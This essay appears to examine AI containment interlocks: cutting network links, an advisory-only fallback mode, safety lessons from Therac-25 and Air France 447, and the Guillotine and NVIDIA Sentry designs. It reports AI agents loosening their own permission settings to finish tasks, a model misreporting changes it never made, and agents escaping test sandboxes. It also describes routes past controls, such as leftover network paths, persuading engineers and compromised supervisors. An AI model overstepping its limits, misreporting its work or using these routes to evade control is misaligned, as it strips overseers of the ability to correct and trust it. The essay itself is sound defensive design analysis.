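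An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25, because the computer could monitor the hardware. The software therefore had to check that the turntable, which moves different equipment into the beam for each type of treatment, was in the right position for the beam being used. The wrong combination can deliver a huge dose.

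In March and April 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, twice entered X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The software took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it didn't check for changes. The screen showed the correction, but the beam settings and the turntable position might still not match. Both patients received overdoses and died. Simulations of the first accident estimated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. AECL told the clinic that an overdose was impossible, and the machine went back into use four days before the second accident.

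A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software added one to a counter on every pass through a set-up routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

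The Therac-20 had the Tyler fault too. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on his machine tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. The deaths in Tyler prompted him to investigate, and he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so nobody was hurt, but they had also made the bug easy to overlook.

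After the second Tyler accident, AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape the switch open. It then planned larger changes, including a circuit that would shut off the beam after one high pulse, independently of the software. The existing software check needed three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. An AECL manager later said these changes, which the clinics hadn't yet received, would have prevented the Yakima accident, although nobody knew about the Yakima bug when AECL planned them. After Yakima, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation, and it asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable as well.

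Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. AECL also had poor software practices and didn't follow up reports of injuries properly. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Still, only a hardware interlock could have worked without anyone finding the bugs first.

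Thirty years after the Therac-25 radiation accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote that designers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants still often replaced hardware backups with software. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them, as it does in a relay box that opens on an API command.

### What a cut can miss

A cut in one cable leaves every other path open. The two examples would have different gaps.

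| Remaining path | Example A: waterworks | Example B: agent cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Management ports | A supplier's maintenance connection to the pump drives | The network that engineers use to restart and reinstall servers |
| Wireless | A mobile modem in a control cabinet | A wireless adapter in a server or a staff laptop |
| Shared storage | A database of plant readings that office computers also use | Disks that machines outside the cluster can read |
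| Credentials already issued | The vendor's passwords for plant equipment | Access keys that an agent has already sent to an outside server |
| People | An operator who enters a bad dose on the AI system's advice | An engineer who carries out a file or runs a command for an agent |

The waterworks' plans show the vendor link as the only outside connection, but plans can be incomplete. Story and den Besten's experiment shows how easily other connections appear. Their diode was physically one-way, but an ordinary cable also joined the two computers directly so that one could control the other, and both were connected to the campus network for remote management. These extra connections were harmless in a test of data transfers, but at a secure site they would have made the diode almost pointless.

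NCSC points out that wireless signals extend beyond the site boundary, so physical security can't contain them. It also advises organisations to list their public internet addresses and scan them for exposed equipment. These scans can find some forgotten connections but may miss a private line, a shared disk or a modem that only makes outgoing connections, so staff also have to trace the cables and search for radio signals.

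In Example A, the interlock also needs a final element on the internal cables that carry the AI system's commands. Example B needs both a cable cut and revoked credentials, because the relay keeps more keys from leaving and revocation disables the ones that have already left. The cluster can't reach the outside services after the interlock trips, so the revocation commands have to come from a computer outside the cluster that the agents can't reach. No final element covers the last row of the table, since a person can carry information past any relay.

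### Stopping an agent with text

Another approach is to put a message where an agent will read it and rely on the model to stop. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park used a benchmark named KILLBENCH to measure how often this works. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests and placed a stop message in the second page each agent visited. They counted how many agents stopped as soon as they reached the message, excluding those that had already refused the request.

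The most effective message, which an automated search had selected, stopped 47% of these agents on average. A handwritten command to stop worked on 46%, and a legal warning on 23%. The highest rate for any combination of model and agent was 98%. But when the agent's own instructions were to ignore such messages, the most effective one worked only 16% of the time. Averaged over all the messages, the stopping rate was 46% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9% for Google's Gemma 4.

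These rates are upper limits, because the test ensured that the agents saw the message. On the open web, an agent might never visit the page, or its software might leave out the message. The messages also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of legitimate tasks with no message, 22% with the most effective message and less than 1% with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between the methods mean little.

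An interlock that relies on text has the same main problem as refusal training, because the model becomes one of the parts that must behave correctly. A website's owner can use text against an agent that runs on someone else's hardware, which is its one advantage, but the cluster's owner has better options.

### Copies running elsewhere

An interlock at one site has no effect on copies of the AI system at other sites. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, raised a similar objection to USA TODAY in September 2026. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its memory and tools. According to Nguyen, a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If one company's model stops responding, the harness can switch to another's. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed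 to stop an agent.

The effect of cutting the link depends on what is outside the site. If the harness runs inside the cluster, the cut isolates it along with the model. If the harness runs elsewhere and only sends requests to the cluster, it loses access to that model but may be able to connect to another. If someone has already copied the model's weights, the copy keeps working. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once weights reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very challenging. Their plans for a worldwide halt therefore combine controls at data centres with measures such as tracking chips and securing weights.

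Defenders of the interlock can reply that it is only meant to protect one site. The job is much easier at that scale. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told USA TODAY that a kill switch for a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy". Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to restrictions at the level of the data centre, but they rate restrictions that depend on software or special chip features as far from ready.

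The reply is convincing for the waterworks. A copy of the model in another country can't change the chlorine dose without a path into the plant, and the interlock is meant to close that path. The reply is less convincing for the agent cluster, where the harm happens on other people's computers and a copy could do the same damage from anywhere. An owner with several clusters would therefore have to connect their interlocks, so that a trip at one site trips the others before the agents there can continue the work. But a single spurious trip would then stop every site at once.

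## What advisory-only mode allows and forbids

Cutting the outside links doesn't stop an AI system from acting inside the site. In Example A, it could still change the chlorine dose over an internal cable. The second half of the trip therefore puts the system into advisory-only mode.

The closest published idea to switching an AI system into advisory-only mode is "progressive autonomy" in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for AI assistants that take the initiative. Under progressive autonomy, an agent switches from acting to assisting or asking when the risk is high or its confidence is low. This switch is built into the agent, whereas an interlock forces it from outside. No published design seems to combine a forced switch with an automatic network cut.

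### Which powers survive a trip

| Power | After a trip | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read live data | Kept, but only for data that the site sends | A data diode pointing towards the AI system |
| Compute | Kept | Nothing, as long as the model runs inside the site |
| Recommend | Kept, on one screen | A display with no connection to the controls |
| Write settings or files | Removed | An open relay in the command cable |
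| Run code | Removed | No power to the machines that run the AI system's tools |
| Send messages | Removed, apart from the staff screen | Open relays in the outside links, and revoked accounts |
| Keep memory | Old notes stay readable, but new ones disappear at the end of each session | Storage that the AI system can't write to |

An AI system often has to send data out to read data. To load a web page, an agent sends out an address, which can contain a stolen password. A database query can contain a command that changes the database. In advisory-only mode, the site should therefore send the AI system a fixed set of readings and accept no requests from it. The agents in Example B would have no web access.

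Whether to allow memory is the hardest question to settle. Many agents keep notes in files and read them at the start of the next session. An intruder's instructions or a harmful plan of the model's own could survive the reset in those notes. But the advice will be worse if the AI system can't remember which pump failed last week. One compromise is to keep the old notes and discard new ones, though staff should hide the old notes too if they suspect tampering. A separate recorder should log everything that appears on the screen, so that investigators have a record the AI system can't edit.

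### Removing the write path

The easiest way to create an advisory-only mode is to tell the model not to act. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested how well such instructions work in Dispach, a program that runs AI agents and gives each one a tool for editing its own settings. In the incident that prompted the study, a user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its list of permitted locations and then wrote the file.

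Agents in one experiment received ordinary requests that they could fulfil by loosening one of six protected settings. Half the requests named the change, and the other half only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. With no protection, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. When an instruction listed the protected settings by name, the model made none of the changes that users named. It still made a forbidden change in 10 of the 36 cases where the request only described a goal, compared with 8 of 36 without the instruction. When the instruction described the forbidden effects instead, the model made no forbidden changes in response to requests that described a goal, but it still made 19 of the 36 changes that users named.

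Hossain and Mahmud then put a check in the editing tool itself. Across two models, the agents attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. Without the count of attempts, a result of zero could mean that no agent had tried. The percentages are rough because the study used only six wordings of each type of request. The check covers only the editing tool, so an agent with command-line access could rewrite the settings file directly.

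An interlock has to remove every path to the controls, not just the official one. The model itself doesn't need to change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the same model can have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another, depending on the tools its owner provides. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends removing an unsafe tool from the agent's list instead of checking permission at each use, because the agent then can't call the tool, argue for an exception or look for gaps in the check.

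A server can also hold back the agent's actions. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, turns write requests into drafts for a person to review unless the owner has temporarily allowed automatic execution. This would be a convenient way to collect recommendations after the interlock trips. But an attacker could take over the server's software, so the waterworks also needs the relay in the command cable.

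The model's list of tools should change when the relay opens. Otherwise the model may keep calling a tool that no longer works and tell staff about a change that it hasn't made. Hossain and Mahmud recorded one reply in which the model claimed the opposite of what the settings file showed. Operators should therefore check the plant's state on their own instruments.

### Advisory mode as a first stage

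Engineers already use advisory modes to introduce AI systems gradually. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a detector at the physics laboratory CERN. The assistant starts with read-only access to the detector's measurements, past alarms and documentation. In a later stage, it could propose commands from a short list of approved procedures. The operator would see a preview of each low-level operation and have to confirm it, and separate software would block the command if the equipment was in the wrong state.

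In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended changes to the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to make them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of about 40% of the energy used for cooling. In 2018, Google let the AI system make the changes itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators had found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out and supervise.

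That complaint matters for any interlock that might stay tripped for days. The direct-control version chooses new settings every five minutes. If an advisory system did the same, operators would receive 288 recommendations a day, and checking each one for two minutes would take 9.6 hours. They would soon want to reset the interlock whether or not anyone had found the cause of the trip. After a trip, the AI system should therefore make recommendations much less often, and only when a change is worth the work.

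In Google's direct-control version, the AI system checked its chosen actions against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional on-site rules at any time. If the AI system violated a safety limit, control moved automatically to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch. This is less than the 40% reported for the advisory version, but they had deliberately restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings, so the figures don't show that advice works better. Their 2018 account covers only the first months of direct control.

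### When the link carries the advice

Google's AI system ran in the cloud. If an interlock had cut the link, the local rules would have kept the building cool, but the site would have lost the AI system's advice as well as its control. When the model runs off-site, an interlock cannot both disconnect it from outside networks and keep its advice available.

Example A avoids this because the AI system runs at the waterworks and uses the vendor's cloud only for monitoring and updates. If the vendor hosted the model, the owner could keep a second model on site for use after a trip, though it might have to be a weaker one. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 30 billion parameters need 60 gigabytes of memory, while those of a model with a trillion parameters need 2 terabytes, which means several expensive servers. Staff should also use the local model regularly so that they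 don't have to learn its weaknesses during an emergency. A different model also may not share the fault that caused the trip.

The other option is a one-way path. An outward data diode could keep sending the plant's readings to the vendor's model after the interlock cut every path for incoming commands. The model's advice would come back by telephone, or on a screen with its own internet connection and no wiring to the plant. An operator would have to enter any change by hand.

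Taking advice from a model hosted by the vendor works if the interlock tripped because of a plant fault or a bad decision by the AI system. It doesn't work if an intruder has taken over the vendor's systems, because the intruder could then write the advice. A waterworks that worries mainly about intruders therefore needs to run a local model or go without advice.

The model in Example B runs inside the cluster, so staff can still question it at a terminal after the interlock disconnects the outside network. They would lose that ability if the agents sent their requests to another company's model.

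### What takes over control

An AI system that can only give advice can't run pumps, so something else has to control the plant after the interlock trips. Control engineers have a standard solution called the Simplex architecture (Sha, 2001; Crenshaw, 2008), which combines two controllers so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A monitor checks for danger and can switch control to a simple safe controller, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from flying into the ground, the safe controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up in a predefined manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled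 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the architecture to limit the authority of an AI controller that engineers can't fully verify.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that the original design's guarantee depends on both the safe controller and the switching module working correctly, and that a provably safe controller can be hard to build. The switch also has to happen while the safe controller can still recover. If the AI system has almost emptied the waterworks' storage tank, conventional pump control can't restore the town's pressure immediately, so the trigger has to leave some margin.

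*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's own version retrains the neural network and can switch back to it automatically. Switching back automatically is reasonable for one of the paper's examples, a rover that came too close to an obstacle. It is a bad idea for an AI interlock because an attacker or a deceptive model could behave well until the switch back, so a person should have to reset the interlock.

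Simplex passes control from one machine to another. Advisory-only mode also passes decisions to people, who may not be ready for them.

### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over from automation in seconds. In their Airbus A330, computers translate stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called control laws. Under "normal law", the computers limit the aircraft's pitch, bank and angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air), so the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. "Alternate law" has fewer protections and replaces the limit on angle of attack with a stall warning. Under "direct law", there are no protections and the stick controls the surfaces directly.

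The change between flight control laws resembles an interlock trip. The computers compare three measurements of airspeed and discard one that is too far from the other two. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes on flight 447 over the Atlantic. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, BEA, reconstructs what happened next. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft was outside its safe limits. It stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed. All 228 people on board died.

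The false readings lasted about a minute at most, and the aircraft had been cruising steadily. The pilots could probably have flown through the problem by holding suitable pitch and engine power, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. But the disconnection surprised them. The captain was resting, the cockpit displayed no clear message that the speed readings disagreed, and neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

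The flight director had also gone into something like advisory-only mode. It displays two crossbars that show the pilot which way to steer. After the failure, only the crew could re-engage the autopilot, but the crossbars disappeared and reappeared on their own several times. BEA could not tell whether the pilots followed them. While the stall warning was active, however, the crossbars contradicted the movements that would have saved the aircraft, and may have led the pilots to believe their own actions were correct. BEA recommended that regulators review whether the crossbars should return only after the crew acts. It also recommended that the crossbars disappear or give correct guidance during a stall warning.

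An AI interlock should latch the advice as well as the controls. After a trip, the advice screen should stay blank until an operator understands the state of the plant and deliberately turns the screen on.

The owner is also responsible for preparing the operators. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying the lower court had overlooked the causal chain behind the pilots' actions. Air France had been accused of not training crews to handle iced-up probes, and Airbus of not warning airlines urgently enough. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

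### A trip at the waterworks

Suppose the waterworks in Example A treats 200 litres a second, and its operators have approved a chlorine dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre. An intruder enters through the vendor link and makes the AI system raise the dose to 6. The intruder's program then contacts an unlisted address, which trips the interlock.

As a fallback, the conventional controllers should load the approved settings from storage that the AI system can't change. Freezing every setting would be simplest, but it would keep the dose at 6.

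The controller also needs to store the chlorine dose rather than the feed rate, and hold that dose constant by measuring the flow and adjusting the feed in proportion. At a flow of 200 litres a second, a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre takes 300 milligrams of chlorine a second. If the controller kept feeding in 300 milligrams a second when the flow fell to 100 litres a second overnight, the dose would double to 3 milligrams per litre.

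A fixed pump speed causes a similar problem. If the pumps deliver 200 litres a second while the town uses 150, the extra water will fill 900 cubic metres of spare tank space in five hours. A conventional level controller would slow the pumps as the tank filled. It should change their speed gradually, because a sudden change can send a pressure surge through the pipes. Google's cooling system also used smooth transfers to avoid sudden changes.

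The relays open in the vendor link and the command cable, the conventional controllers load the approved settings, and the pumps move gradually to their new speed. The operators get a single alarm showing what caused the trip, which settings now apply and what to do first. The first step here is to test the water by hand, because the tank may already contain overdosed water, which opening the relays won't remove.

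Once the operators have dealt with the water, they can turn on the advice screen if they still trust the AI system. Suppose the river then becomes muddy and the AI system recommends a dose of 1.7. An operator tests a sample, agrees and types the new dose into the conventional controller. The controller rejects anything outside the approved range of 1 to 2, so the AI system couldn't have restored the dose of 6 even with the operator's agreement.

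### Will people check the advice?

The safety argument for advisory-only mode is that the AI system can cause harm only if people act on its advice, and people check the advice first.

An AI system usually needs a channel it can act through to cause harm, but it can also cause harm by leaving something out of its advice. If a plant's operators rely on it to notice failing sensors, it can do damage by not mentioning one. The plant therefore needs conventional alarms that work without the AI system.

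Whether people are the only channel depends on finding every cable, modem and access key, and on what happens to the text on the screen. If a maintenance program automatically turns recommendations into work orders, or another AI agent acts on them, the AI system can still act without a person's approval, so the screen should have no connection to any other software.

The claim that people check the advice is the weakest part of the argument. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it. The flight director on flight 447 may have caused it, and so may the permission requests in Anthropic's experiment, where testers approved most of the dangerous commands. In both cases the automation only showed a cue or a command, whereas a language model can also produce arguments for its recommendation.

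*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the AI system raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

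Participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

These results may not apply to a control room, because the participants were paid volunteers discussing politics and charity with AI systems that the researchers had told to persuade them. A trained operator can also check a claim about water by testing a sample, which isn't possible with a policy opinion. But an operator under pressure may not have time to test every claim, and the study gives reason to doubt that people will sense when an AI system is wrong.

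### Making advice safer

Hackenburg and colleagues' results support limiting how much advice an AI system gives. Their AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A simple program between the model and the screen could enforce such a limit, which would suit a waterworks better than a cockpit. But the restricted AI system was still as persuasive as elite debaters with coaching, so the limit doesn't make persuasion harmless.

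A fixed format restricts the advice itself. In *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper on AI control of communication networks, a language model recommends a direction of change but not its size. It must choose from a list of allowed actions and justify its choice with numbers from the data, and it cannot include web links or blocks of code. At the waterworks, the AI system might be allowed to recommend only "raise", "hold" or "lower", with each step worth 0.1 milligrams per litre. An operator who accepted every bad recommendation would go from 1.5 to the upper limit of 2 in five steps. If the controller allowed one step an hour, this would take at least four hours. The justification is still free text that could mislead the operator, so its numbers should come straight from the plant's instruments.

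The list of allowed recommendations should leave out "reset the interlock". An AI system trying to regain its powers, or an intruder who controls it, would have an obvious reason to recommend a reset. Staff should use other evidence to decide whether to reset the interlock.

Software can also check the advice before a person sees it. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests language models on industrial advice this way. The model fills in a structured record of a proposed action, and an independent evaluator determines whether the action is admissible and, if not, identifies the first requirement it fails. ADMITBench is a benchmark, not a plant protection system, but keeping the evaluator separate from the model would also be useful after a trip. The checker needs its own sensors where possible, as a trip does.

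Checks can also make people less careful. Suppose a checker misses 1 bad recommendation in 20 and an operator misses 1 in 10. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in 200 gets past both. But if the operator starts to trust the checker and misses half of what it lets through, the figure rises to 1 in 40. The checker is still worth having, but the owner shouldn't multiply the two original error rates and treat the result as proven.

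A hard limit in the conventional controller is more reliable than any of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. It can't catch advice that is within the approved range but wrong for that day's water, so the operator still needs to run their own test.

### When full shutdown is better

Switching the AI system off is a better safe state than advisory-only mode when its advice isn't worth the risk. This may be true most of the time at a waterworks with good conventional controls and experienced staff, because the pumps keep running and the operators lose only the system's recommendations. The advice is more valuable where staff no longer know how to run the plant without it, but those staff are also the least able to recognise bad advice. An owner who finds that the plant can't run without the AI system should train the operators before relying on advisory-only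 mode.

Whether the model should keep giving advice after a trip also depends on the cause. If the cause was a failed sensor or unexpected traffic on the vendor's link, and the local model appears unaffected, its advice may still be useful. If an integrity signal shows that someone has changed the model or its software, none of its output can be trusted, and the logic solver should cut power to the model as well as to the links. It should do the same if no qualified person is on duty to check the advice.

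In Example B, full shutdown should usually be the default. No town depends on the agents, and the cluster's logs are better evidence of what they did than their own explanations. An agent that has just tried to break into another company's computers could also use the terminal to persuade an engineer to run a command or reconnect a cable. If investigators want to question the model later, they can use a saved copy on an isolated machine.

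The main drawback of cutting the power is that it erases the machines' working memory, which may include evidence. The owner can reduce this loss by continuously sending logs to a separate recorder. Pausing the machines and copying their memory would preserve more, but copying 2 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes almost 27 minutes. The relays should open before the copying starts, and the agents should stay paused until it ends.

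## Two designs for AI systems: Guillotine and NVIDIA Sentry

Two designs, Guillotine and Sentry, have many of the parts described so far. Guillotine is an academic proposal for a data centre that could hold a dangerous model, and its paper describes no working version. Sentry is an NVIDIA product that monitors AI agents from a separate processor and can cut them off. Neither seems to include an advisory-only mode, but an owner could build one from either design's parts.

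### How Guillotine separates the model from its supervisor

In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a new kind of hypervisor, a program that runs other software in isolation and controls its access to the machine. They assume the model may be malicious and may study its sandbox to find a way out.

An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the software it controls. Both leave traces in the same circuits, from which a program can sometimes work out secrets, for example by timing its own memory reads. Guillotine avoids this by giving the hypervisor its own cores and memory. No wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. Wires in the other direction let the hypervisor pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or turn off its power. The hypervisor can also stop the model from writing new program code into memory,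 so the model can't rewrite itself while it runs.

The model has no direct access to the network, the disks or even the GPUs, the chips that do most of its calculations. It reaches them only through "ports", channels that the supervisor grants and monitors. Suppose an agent in Example B tries to send a file to an outside server. The model's core writes the request into a shared area of memory and signals one of the supervisor's cores. That core reads the request and, if it is acceptable, sends the file itself and puts the server's reply in the shared area. A malicious model might try to overwhelm the supervisor with thousands of signals, so the hardware limits how fast they can arrive.

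The supervisor also keeps records for a detector that looks for misbehavior. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box. They suggest it could screen the text going into and out of the model or watch its internal calculations, but they give no error rates. Guillotine therefore has the same problem with false alarms and missed dangers as any other interlock that relies on a classifier.

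As a fail-safe, the system reboots into a state with the power off and the cables disconnected if the supervisor's software fails one of its own checks or its processor reports an unexpected hardware fault.

### The six isolation levels

Guillotine has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to the destruction of the equipment.

| Level | What the model can do | State of the equipment | What a return to normal requires |
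|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Use its ports while the supervisor watches | Running | Nothing |
| 2. Probation | Use only the inputs and outputs that the control console allows | Running, sometimes with extra logging | Five votes |
| 3. Severed | Use no ports | Powered, so that the supervisor can examine the model | Five votes |
| 4. Offline | Nothing | No power, and all outside cables disconnected | Five votes |
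| 5. Decapitation | Nothing | As in level 4, but with the cables damaged | Five votes and new cables |
| 6. Immolation | Nothing | Destroyed by fire, flooding or other physical means | A new data centre |

Advisory-only mode would fall between probation and severed. Probation can leave the model with some power to act, such as access to a tool. A severed model can't send text to a screen or use its GPUs, which it reaches through ports, so staff couldn't ask it a question. The supervisor can feed it simulated inputs, but this is for investigating the model rather than getting advice from it.

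An advisory-only level would keep three kinds of port open: one connecting the model to its GPUs, one bringing in a fixed set of readings and the staff's questions, and one carrying text to the staff's screen. An owner could treat this as a strict form of probation, but with a separate level, the restrictions would already be set when the interlock tripped, so nobody would have to choose them during an emergency.

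The bigger change would be to give Guillotine separate switches for the network and the power. Guillotine first disconnects the cables physically at level 4, which also turns off the model. At levels 2 and 3, only the supervisor's software and the chips separate the model from the outside network. An interlock of the kind described here has to disconnect the outside cables while the model stays on.

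### Who can change the level

Guillotine's software can move the system to a stricter isolation level by itself, but only the administrators can move it to a looser one. They do this at a control console with its own wires to the supervisor's cores. Three of the seven administrators must agree to tighten the isolation, and five must agree to relax it. A hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that protects cryptographic keys) enforces the five-vote rule.

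Software may tighten the isolation level but not loosen it. However, at probation or severed, a compromised supervisor could leave the official level unchanged and secretly pass the model's messages through. It can't do this once the cables are disconnected, which is another reason to disconnect them early.

The votes have these consequences:

- Three administrators can force a shutdown even if the other four object.
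- Three can also veto a relaxation, because the other four are one vote short.
- Four corrupted administrators can't release the model, and the three honest ones can still shut it down.
- Five corrupted administrators can release the model, and the two honest ones don't have enough votes to shut it down again.

Suppose each administrator independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least five of the seven are corrupt is about 1 in 5,700, while the chance that at least three are is about 1 in 39. So the rules make a wrongful release much less likely than a wrongful shutdown. However, the administrators' decisions may not be independent, because one persuasive model could influence all seven. That would be a common-cause failure (one cause that disables several redundant parts at once).

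A wrongful shutdown could also be permanent. Three votes are enough to move the system to any stricter level, so three corrupted administrators could order the destruction of the data centre. The paper also sets no limit on how far the software may tighten restrictions on its own, so in principle a false alarm could have the same result. An owner who installed the two destructive levels would want to require more votes for them and stop the software from triggering them automatically.

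Relaxing the isolation requires five people to be available, so a spurious trip at night might keep the system down until morning.

The supervisor's cores and the control console also exchange heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. Staff then lose the model's advice, but going offline is sensible because nothing would enforce the limits of an advisory-only mode without a working supervisor. The console operates the switches that disconnect the cables, and Mickens and colleagues don't explain what would operate them if the console crashed. Relays that stay closed only while a heartbeat arrives would solve this problem.

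### What it would take to build Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* calls for new chips with special features, including separate memory and control wires for the two kinds of core. *Governed MCP* (2026), a paper on controlling the tools that agents use, describes Guillotine as a design for existing processors with custom chips as a later step, but the original paper doesn't support that reading. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical". It also cites a warning that chips usually take years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones.

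The design also depends on many parts working correctly. Mickens and colleagues list the chips, the supervisor's software, the detector and the physical switches as trusted parts, and they trust the administrators only partly. They recommend proving mathematically that the supervisor's software is free of certain kinds of bug, which they admit is very laborious. Before loading a model, the console would check cryptographically that it was connected to genuine chips running the approved software. Inspectors would visit periodically to look for tampering and for extra hardware that the model might have persuaded a technician to install.

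Another rule would keep contained models from improving each other over a direct link. A Guillotine system identifies itself to every computer it connects to and refuses connections from other Guillotine systems. The models could still exchange messages through an ordinary website that both could reach.

### How Sentry works

NVIDIA (2026) announced Sentry on 28 September, after several AI companies had reported that their agents broke out of test environments. Sentry is the hardware-based part of a package. The software part, OpenShell, is an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a supervisor program checks each agent's outgoing requests, and the operating system's kernel (its core) limits the files and processes that the agent can use. *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes rules that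 take into account which program is making a request, where the request is going and what kind it is.

Sentry is there in case an agent gets past OpenShell. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate network processor of the kind described earlier. NVIDIA's design runs the agent's harness and tools on one set of processors and the model on another, with BlueField-4 on the only path between them. An agent has to query its model to decide on its next step, so Sentry can inspect the messages between them without relying on the agent to report its own behavior.

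NVIDIA (2026) gave more detail in a technical post on 21 October. The agent's traffic has to pass through a proxy called DOCA Tower. A second component, DOCA Argus, reads the memory of the agent's machine to see what is running there. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of the post, the proxy decrypts the agent's requests and checks them against written rules, which can depend on whether the agent's software matches an approved version. AI classifiers can also check the messages, either before they pass or separately.

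If an intruder in Example B replaced an agent's program with a modified copy, the agent's requests might look normal, but the program's digital fingerprint would no longer match the approved one. This mismatch is an integrity signal, and Sentry could respond to it by refusing to pass the requests on to the model.

When Sentry cuts an agent off from its model, the agent can no longer plan new steps, but programs it has already started elsewhere keep running.

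Quarantining an agent in this way is almost the reverse of advisory-only mode, which keeps the model available and removes the tools. But the model is on separate hardware, so after Sentry quarantined the agents, the owner's staff could still question the model from a terminal with no tools attached. The terminal would need its own path to the model, one that the agents could not use.

One product for BlueField has a milder response. *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA*, a page by the security vendor TrendAI, lists a read-only mode for activity that is "suspicious but not confirmed". This mode stops a program from changing stored files, which is part of what advisory-only mode does. But a program that can read confidential files may still be able to send them out, so the owner would also have to disconnect it from outside networks.

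### Detection time and quarantine time

NVIDIA says that Sentry quarantines and stops an agent "in milliseconds" if it tries to move outside its software boundary. This figure is useful only alongside the time Sentry takes to detect the attempt. Detection may take about as long as the stop itself when a request breaks a written rule, because the proxy can check the request before letting it through, but it could take much longer when a classifier has to detect a gradual change in behavior.

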